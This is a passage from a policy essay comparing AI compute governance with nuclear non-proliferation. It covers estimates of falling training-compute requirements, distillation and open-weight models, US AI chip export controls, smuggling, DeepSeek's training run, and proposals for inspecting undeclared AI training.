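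The two terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to methods that need less training data. The paper argues that such methods can help small firms compete with companies that own huge datasets, but that the large companies can use them too and may earn more from them. For example, a better model that raises customers' activity by 5% is worth more to a company with more customers.

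Pilz and colleagues give the example of a capability that no developer can afford at first. As efficiency improves, a company that spends heavily to lead the field reaches it. Later, a firm with a moderate budget can train a similar model, and eventually a research group or an individual can. By then the leading company has used the same improvements to go further.

Leading companies have also spent more each year. Companies' investment in training compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Leading companies also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost none of this information for GPT-4, so its advances now reach competitors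 mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

The leaders' advantage shrinks where useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company that spends more on them gains almost nothing while smaller ones catch up. Enriched uranium is similar. Once a state has 90% material, better centrifuges give it more material, not better material, and a latecomer's uranium works as well as a superpower's. General AI systems have no known ceiling of this sort, so cheaper training may do less to close the gap between leaders and followers than cheaper enrichment did.

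Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to be the first to reach most of the dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a biological weapon. Those companies and their governments would then have some time to prepare. In cybersecurity, they could use their stronger models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may fail in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design. Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large training run. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and similar tools could help people develop biological weapons.

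Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson found evidence of both effects in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compares the training compute of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, and the best model at the end of the period took about 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start. Companies seldom publish their compute figures, so some are outside estimates, but the pattern held without the estimates.

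At scores below the top, compute mattered less and efficiency mattered more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15%, corrected for guessing, fell fiftyfold. A model first passed that score in January 2023, so the fall took at most 26 months, a rate of at least sixfold a year. When small developers are included, the total reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

### How researchers measure the fall

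For some time, the usual estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of English text. They estimated how performance rises with compute and attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

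The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This older figure is probably too low for current systems, because developers now also get large gains from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. It remains in use as a cautious estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines it with other measurements and takes 1.9-fold a year as the bottom of its range.

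Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about sixfold. Models from different years are hard to compare because models soon reach the top score on any one test, so the team fitted 179 models and 38 tests to a single scale. On that scale, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty.

The team then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where k is the gain from more compute and b represents the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability came from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168),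 or about six, each year.

The result depends heavily on k, and the team had only twelve models from which to estimate it. The first two Llama generations imply a yearly fall of four- or fivefold. Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, because extra compute added less capability there, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The team found the Llama 3.1 figure suspicious but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

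The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a capability shrinks after a model first reaches it. He took capability scores from an index that averages ten tests and set a threshold every five points. For each threshold, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them.

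The median fall across these lines was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds Scher trusted most came to 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The rates for individual thresholds ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold.

Scher acknowledged that his method tends in some ways to overstate how fast the required compute falls. It uses the smallest training run at each threshold, so one model whose compute is underestimated can set the trend. An inefficient first model also exaggerates the fall. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took a great deal of compute to pass one threshold, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with roughly a tenth as much, though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week.

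In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had produced the result. Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought that developers increasingly train for the tests, which would exaggerate progress. The critic forecast about a 13-fold fall over the following year on the same index, not far from Scher's 20.

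Catch-up is close to the access effect, and it is more useful than the performance effect for understanding how a capability spreads. Leaders care more about the performance effect, which is what better methods add to their largest runs. A single figure for algorithmic efficiency can hide a difference between the two effects. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out models known to be distilled from stronger ones, while Scher includes them because a latecomer would use any help available.

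Epoch AI found that margins of error in the main studies ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The reviewer's best guess was a tenfold fall each year, probably between 2-fold and 50-fold, once post-training is included. The evidence is weak because companies keep their compute figures private and researchers have to fill the gaps with doubtful assumptions. One study, for example, assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. Another researcher calculated that this assumption alone could make the true growth rate up to nine times slower. Still, several methods with different weaknesses point to a fall of several times a year, and it would be surprising if they were all wrong in the same direction.

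### What the rates mean for one capability

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by the same factor every year, then after three years it will need 10²⁶ FLOP divided by the cube of that factor.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Needed after three years | Years until 1% of the original compute is enough |
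|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.7 |

The first figure is roughly the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3.2-Exp model in 2025, according to an estimate that MIRI quotes. The second is a little over half the compute of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The third is less than GPT-3 needed in 2020. At the slowest rate of decline, reaching the capability would still take a serious company, while at the fastest of the three, a well-funded university group could probably afford it.

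If the amount of computing a dollar buys continues to double every two years, cheaper hardware cuts the cost by a further factor of 2.8 over the three years. The total fall is then about 76-fold at the slowest rate and more than 11,000-fold at the fastest.

If the leading developers' largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would be 125 times as large after three years. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, it would be equivalent to a run about 3,400 times the size of today's at today's efficiency. The capability in the example would have spread by then, but it would no longer be the most advanced.

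Any of these rates may not hold for three years. At sixtyfold a year, the requirement would drop to 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after three years. That is only a few times what the specialised AlphaFold needed, which is hard to believe for a general model of today's best quality. Scher's data cover little more than two years, and a fast early decline may come from improvements that developers can make only once.

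### Why smaller developers may gain less

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Better data probably accounts for part of it. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and purpose-made text, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A small developer with the right algorithm but poor data would get much less out of its compute.

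The scale of training may account for another part of the fall in cost. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older design it replaced. With 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, all the improvements tested together made training only about eight times more efficient. The gain grew with the size of the run, and by extrapolation it would exceed 20,000-fold at around 10²³ FLOP. The change of design accounts for 72% of that extrapolated gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from better balancing the size of the model with the amount of data.

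The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the larger figure relies on the trend continuing over a further hundred-thousandfold increase in compute. If it does, some algorithmic advances are of little use to anyone who cannot afford large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past advances have mostly favoured large runs. On that view, capabilities would eventually stagnate if developers stopped adding compute, because they could no longer make use of better algorithms. It also accepts that researchers with little compute might instead find methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

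Part of the know-how also stays inside companies. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the most efficient major developer got about 60 times as much from its compute as a typical small one. At modest scores, roughly half the efficiency gains came from company-specific methods and the rest from methods shared across the field. Nvidia and Microsoft were nearly tied for the highest rank on this measure, although neither built the most capable models. A company may therefore be good at making small models without leading the field.

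These findings are hard to reconcile with the 8,000-fold fall among small developers unless the small developers had help. Much of that help probably came from stronger existing models.

### Distillation and open-weight models

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT language model with about 3% of the training compute. Developers can also use a strong model to write new training data for a weaker one. Either method may have helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less compute.

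Distillation produces an access effect with little or no performance effect. It lets developers reach existing capabilities at lower cost, but does not by itself let them surpass the strongest available model. It also makes efficiency look better than it is, because researchers usually count only the compute for the smaller model and leave out what was spent on the larger one. That omission hardly matters to a latecomer who has access to the larger model.

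A company that sells access to its model over the internet can charge for it, add safeguards and refuse customers, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from its Claude models. A company loses this control when it releases a model's weights. Meta could not take back the weights of Llama 2 after releasing them in July 2023. A government or a competitor might also steal weights that a developer meant to keep private.

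Open-weight models have followed the best private ones fairly closely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 estimates of the delay, one of about a year and the other of a few months to a year. In the paper's own data for November 2025, open-weight models gave the best value at low and middle prices, while private models mostly held the top scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions. The delay can differ between tasks, and a general score may not show how soon open-weight models acquire a particular dangerous skill.

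A one-year delay is shorter than any of the waits in the worked example, so someone who wants a capability will often get it sooner by downloading a model than by waiting for training to become cheap. Falling training costs matter most when every leading developer keeps its weights private, or when a group wants to train a model without safeguards from the start.

### Rising costs at run time

Anyone who has the weights still has to pay to run the model. Gundlach and colleagues combined test results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell about five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a roughly threefold annual fall to algorithmic efficiency. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the top score rose between threefold and 18-fold a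 year.

The cost of reaching a given capability can fall while the cost of the best result rises. If the price of run-time computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times more. Newer models use more computing because they are larger and many work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI.

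The cost of running models weakens the claim that AI is becoming cheap for everyone. On GPQA-Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending, and models below a fixed price had nearly stopped improving. The best performance could therefore become available mainly to users with large budgets. The pattern was much weaker for competition mathematics and for repairing software, though the software data covered only 21 prices. In mathematics, after about three months, a model that cost 10 cents to test matched performance that had previously cost a dollar.

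Run-time costs also distort the training estimates. A model that reasons at length can score well after a small training run, so it looks efficient even though each use costs more. Scher thought running costs mattered little for catastrophic misuse and cited a study in which a successful software attack cost about $24 in model use. A criminal could afford that, but a harder task might need thousands of attempts or far longer reasoning. High running costs probably delay the spread of the newest capabilities by some months or years, until the same performance becomes cheaper.

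### The counterpart of the centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues compare training to enrichment and chips to centrifuges. They see compute as easier to govern than data or algorithms, for reasons that also applied to gaseous diffusion plants. A large training run is detectable because it uses so many chips and so much power. Officials can count its operations much as they count units of separative work. Chips are also physical goods that a supplier can withhold, and a few companies dominate several steps in making them.

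It is unclear what in AI corresponds to the move from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges. Chips perform computation as centrifuges perform enrichment, but centrifuges mattered for proliferation because they shrank the plant that a state needed. Algorithmic progress has a similar effect in AI, since it reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. Sastry and colleagues list it, along with better hardware, as a limit on what controlling compute can achieve. Algorithmic progress also tends to make training harder to detect, because a smaller run needs fewer chips and less power.

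Progress in algorithms may also be as uneven as progress in centrifuges was. If most of the gain since 2012 came from the Transformer and one later correction, as experiments on small models suggest, regulators who plan for costs to fall steadily by a factor of three each year could face several years' worth of decline in a single advance. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar experience in 1960, when the centrifuge, which the Manhattan Project had abandoned, became practical within a few years.

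Centrifuges made each unit of separative work cheaper, but a bomb's worth of uranium still takes about as many units as it did in 1945, because Dirac's formula fixes the number for a given feed, product and waste. Cheaper chips are the closer counterpart, since they lower the cost of each operation. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, as if the separative work for a bomb fell by two-thirds or more every year.

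A legal limit in separative work would therefore keep its meaning for decades, while a limit in FLOP goes out of date. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), governments that want to restrict dangerous training would have to keep lowering any threshold for runs on monitored computers, and some developers could move to clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably no longer be feasible.

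## Whether export lists work for AI chips, models and know-how

Supplier states tried to control centrifuges through a small group of governments with authority over the sellers, a common list of physical goods, and safeguards as a condition of supply. Since October 2022 the United States has tried a similar method on the chips that train AI models. Chips are easier to identify than centrifuge parts and come from far fewer makers, so controlling the goods and their sellers works better than it did for enrichment. But the United States has not found a stable condition of supply, and it has no common list with the other important countries.

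### Few makers and a recognisable product

Chip production depends on a few companies. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes. Khan's associates, by comparison, drew on 13 countries for Libya's order and could commission many of the parts from ordinary engineering workshops, which cannot make advanced AI chips.

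AI chips are also easy to recognise, because each has a model name and a published performance figure. Malaysia's nuclear experts, by contrast, could not tell whether the casings in the photographs belonged to a centrifuge. Some American exporters must now report the product, its performance and the quantity every month.

The United States has also restricted the goods a country would need to make its own chips, as the nuclear suppliers did with equipment for making centrifuges. In December 2024 it added entries to its export list for chip-making equipment and for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

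An official can recognise an AI chip without knowing who will use it. Hardly anyone needs a centrifuge except to separate isotopes, but online retailers, banks and universities all buy AI chips for ordinary purposes. To a licensing officer, an order of 5,000 chips for a data centre in Johor looks like hundreds of others.

### Performance thresholds and the chips beneath them

| Date | Main change in US controls |
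|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | New performance measures; wider coverage of countries and of Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement; never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China |
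| November 2026 | Controls on rented computing; licences for five more countries |

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, exceeded both. The company then sold China the H800, which had the same processor but slower links, so it needed no licence.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped using the speed of a chip's links to other chips as a test. It relied instead on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak speed, and on TPP per unit of chip area. BIS presented the change as reinforcing the 2022 controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, so it is better suited to running models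 than to training them. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented a few months later.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, call Nvidia's conduct repeated circumvention of the controls. The sales were lawful, though, and any numerical limit encourages companies to design products just below it. Pakistan similarly bought unfinished rotor tubes because the rules covered finished centrifuges. The American government took about a year to close the gap that allowed sales of Nvidia's H800 chip, while the Zangger Committee took nearly ten to describe centrifuges in detail. Even so, Chinese companies had a year to stock up.

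### DeepSeek's training run

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used such a stock to train V3, a language model released in December 2024 that came close to the leading American ones on many tests. According to its technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

This figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, as the technical report said, and because it is based on rental prices, it also leaves out the cost of owning the machines. Many readers still took it for the price of building the model. Buying the 2,048 H800s would have cost some $60 million at about $30,000 a chip, a typical price for that generation. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000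 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, in servers worth around $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed that estimate, and the chips also served other projects. The rental figure is the better guide to what a competitor who already knew the method would pay to repeat the final training run, while the $1.6 billion is closer to the cost of developing the method.

DeepSeek's engineers got round the H800's slow links partly by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. The 2022 rule made their work harder but did not prevent it. This is weak evidence that chip controls do nothing. DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were legal, so its training run mostly tested a threshold that Washington had already abandoned. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had some interest in saying so,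 but the effort his staff put into getting round the slow links supports his claim.

DeepSeek's extra work has a parallel in Iraq, which made listed goods from unlisted industrial ones. Iraq's extra work mostly delayed it, whereas DeepSeek's work led to methods that it published, so every other developer could use them, including those with better chips.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers have also obtained chips that the rules forbid. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. If the allegation is right, the scheme was worth about 25 times as much as Khan's whole deal with Libya, which American officials valued at $100 million.

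Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, counting servers and cooling, that would be very roughly 750,000 to a million chips. Neither organisation can observe the trade directly, and the second figure rests on one firm's unpublished data.

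Servers go to a company in a third country and an intermediary sends them on, a method that would have been familiar to Khan's associates. Weight is little obstacle to a buyer with a shipping agent and a plausible address, although Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, once remarked that one of its systems weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a pocket. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, after investigating for more than two years whether it had diverted chips to China. Nvidia says it had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

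The government also began to require licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement had previously covered about 40 countries, along with companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed state (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

### Rented computing

A Chinese company that could rent computing capacity did not need to smuggle chips. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to it. BIS (2026) justified the change as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

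A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to a company based in, or owned from, China or another embargoed state. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together toward this threshold. The duty continues after delivery, so an operator that later starts renting to such a customer must ask for authorisation, and one already doing so has 90 days to get a licence or stop. The supplier must keep records of how the operator checks its customers, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026).

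This rule closely resembles the catch-all rule that the nuclear suppliers adopted in 2004, since the licence depends on the user, and it has the same weakness. A Chinese developer can rent computing power through a company that hides its ownership, and the data centre has a commercial reason not to check carefully. The courts might also not uphold the rule. BIS itself had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it was not sure it already had that power.

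Businesses still took the rule seriously. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled in the rule's first weeks. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them in foreign data centres.

### What buyers have to accept

The nuclear suppliers sold listed goods to buyers who accepted inspection, which gave those buyers a reason to cooperate. The American chip controls began as an outright refusal to sell, and both attempts to allow sales under conditions instead have gone badly.

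The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It divided countries into close allies, which could buy AI chips freely, embargoed states, which could not buy them at all, and everyone else, which could buy limited quantities. Companies that met security and reporting standards could build larger data centres. The rule resembled the trigger list more than any other chip control did, since buyers could gain access by accepting outside requirements. Many governments resented being placed in the middle group. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres that rented to Chinese companies multiplied in Singapore and its neighbours.

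President Trump then chose conditional sales to China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, and a rule followed in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, the buyers had to screen their own dealings, and the government collected a 25% tariff. Most of these terms protect American customers or raise revenue for the government, and none lets an inspector see what the chips are training.

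Officials approved 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the licence records public in November. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

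Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the committee that H200 shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). A trade press report, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026), also described deliveries that month as negligible, although more buyers held licences.

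By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Its officials did not approve the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had presumably not yet booked most of these as sales, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price.

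Pakistan, Iran and Libya took whatever centrifuge equipment they could get. China, by contrast, can turn away good foreign chips because it has its own chip makers and wants customers for them. A seller that offers access in return for inspections has little to bargain with when the buyer's government is already limiting purchases.

### One country's list

The American list applies abroad because almost the whole industry uses American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan or Korea can need an American licence if its makers used American software or equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended that reach. The Netherlands and Japan, the other main sources of chip-making machines, have parallel controls, which they adopted after American pressure.

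A single government can change its export controls faster than the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it can also reverse them faster. The United States went eighteen months between the AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement because two administrations disagreed. The Group decides by consensus, so its list changes slowly, but no single election can undo it. Unilateral controls also burden allies that did not choose them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based in Israel, for example, cannot qualify for the new "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already hold a separate approval.

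The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members keep a common list of dual-use goods, might have taken on the task. But it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions.

The lack of a shared list does limited harm for now, because a buyer that Washington refuses can't get equally good chips elsewhere. That will change if Chinese chips improve enough to export. The nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem in 1975, when the Soviet Union and France could each have undercut the others, and they solved it by bringing both into the group. Washington can hardly do that with China while China is the main target of the controls.

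Chinese analysts argue that the controls are speeding up the shift to domestic chips. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, quotes several who expect tighter limits to push companies that way. The newspaper has an incentive to call the controls futile, but the argument has a precedent in Iran, which learned to build its own centrifuges after years of buying poor ones. The article also cites a CNBC report that tighter controls could widen the gap between the best Chinese and American models through 2027. China's chip production may improve even as its models fall further behind.

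Chips are also much harder to copy than centrifuges. Iran could make do with a centrifuge design from the 1970s, but China has to catch up with chips that improve every year, without the lithography machines that only ASML makes.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

A fixed limit on computing quickly goes out of date as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre can rent a Chinese company about 750 H100s without a licence. The H800s that trained V3 had the same processing speed, so 750 H100s would need about five months to supply the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train it. Efficiency has improved since V3 appeared in December 2024. If it triples each year, the slowest rate in common use, a model as good as V3 would need a ninth of the computing two years later, and the 750 chips could train it in about 17 days. At a sixfold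 yearly gain, they would take four or five days.

V3 itself is no cause for alarm, since it is far behind the best models of late 2026, but in a few years the same arithmetic will apply to the models officials do worry about. To keep V3's level of capability as far out of reach as it was in 2024, they would have to cut the limit from 12 million TPP to about 1.3 million, or 83 chips, an amount many ordinary businesses rent.

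To revise a threshold, officials would first have to decide which capability it stands for, which no American chip rule states. They would then have to measure regularly how much computing that capability takes, including in runs whose details companies keep secret. They would also need the legal power to change the figure quickly and enough staff to handle the extra applications. The IAEA publishes its official edition of the suppliers' guidelines every three years. If efficiency tripled each year, a compute threshold revised on that schedule would be off by a factor of 27 before each update.

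Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically review the computing technologies they control and leave small-scale computing alone. Governments can do both for a few years, until efficiency improves so much that a threshold low enough to cover the dangerous runs also covers small ones.

In practice Washington has moved the line up. The H200 has more than three times the 4,800 TPP limit of 2023, and it became available to China under licence because Nvidia had since produced a better chip. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Blackwell chips, the next generation, could follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Raising the line as the leaders' chips improve makes sense if the purpose is to keep China a fixed distance behind. But if the purpose is to keep a particular dangerous capability out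 of reach, the line has to fall as methods improve. Washington has appealed to both purposes without choosing between them.

### Model weights and technical knowledge

The AI Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of the models trained with the most computation. It exempted weights that a developer had already published, much as the nuclear suppliers' guidelines exempt technology in books and journals. The control never operated, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

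Export controls do little to protect private model weights, because the companies that hold them don't want to export them and thieves ignore licensing rules. The Dutch had the same problem with A. Q. Khan, who copied centrifuge designs in breach of rules that the plant did not enforce. Someone with centrifuge drawings still had years of engineering to do, while someone who copies a weights file can run the model the same day. For private weights, the developer's physical and digital security matters far more than any export list.

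Know-how spreads through published papers, staff who change employers and the outputs of models. Export law can cover a consultant who trains a foreign team, and nuclear suppliers now accept that controls apply to intangible transfers of this kind. Export law is much harder to apply to DeepSeek's published methods, or to a developer that distils a model by collecting its outputs through thousands of ordinary customer accounts.

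### The dispute over denial

The best-known case for denying chips is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, which might use AI to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid and which threats may not deter. They do not propose using chip denial to hold back China, and instead expect great powers to restrain one another through the threat of sabotage. They want governments to track every high-end chip, as governments try to do with fissile material, and to stop smuggling, protect model weights and make companies block malicious use.

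This aim is narrower than that of current American policy, and more achievable. China, the country most likely to become a rival seller of chips, could in principle join the effort, since it also has reason to keep such tools from terrorists. The nuclear suppliers did something similar during the Cold War. The plan is weakest where methods keep improving, because a group that needs only a few dozen chips will not appear in any inventory of large shipments, and a group that downloads a model does not need to train one.

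The most direct rebuttal, published in AI Frontiers, is that AI has no input that governments can withhold the way they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, Chinese firms will eventually learn to make them, and open-weight models slightly behind the leading ones are good enough for most purposes. Export controls therefore buy time, and governments should decide how to use it. Klyman and Piliero accept that chips can be controlled but think that nobody can contain a model after its release. They would focus on agreements about conduct, such as a joint US-Chinese promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations.

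The critics are right about released models. Their contrast with the nuclear case is less convincing because it overstates what nuclear controls achieved. Centrifuges made fissile material less scarce, and on Kemp's evidence the export lists only delayed a determined state, though the delay still helped in Libya. Chip controls could therefore be worthwhile even if they only buy time, depending mainly on how long the delay lasts and whether anyone uses it.

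The proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors also requires chips that can report their location. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that can indicate which country a chip is operating in, which it offers to customers as an option. It has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

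## Whether inspections could find undeclared AI training

Location reporting would help inspectors track only the chips that owners had declared. A government that trained a dangerous model in secret would leave the chips out of its declaration, as Iraq left out its enrichment buildings. Inspectors could probably find a secret run as large as today's biggest, because it would need tens of thousands of chips in a conspicuous building. They would probably miss a run that reached the same capability a few years later with a small fraction of the compute.

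No treaty yet gives anyone the right to inspect for undeclared AI training, so the case for such inspections rests on proposals, the record of nuclear inspections, and a few attempts to map data centres from public information.

### Proposals modelled on nuclear inspections

Baker (2023) made an early case for adapting nuclear methods in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, arguing that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty would be no harder than problems governments had already solved in nuclear arms control. Under his scheme, each state would give an international body the location and unique identifier of each of its advanced AI chips, and inspectors would check the list. Baker offered the scheme as evidence that accounting for chips could work, not as a policy recommendation.

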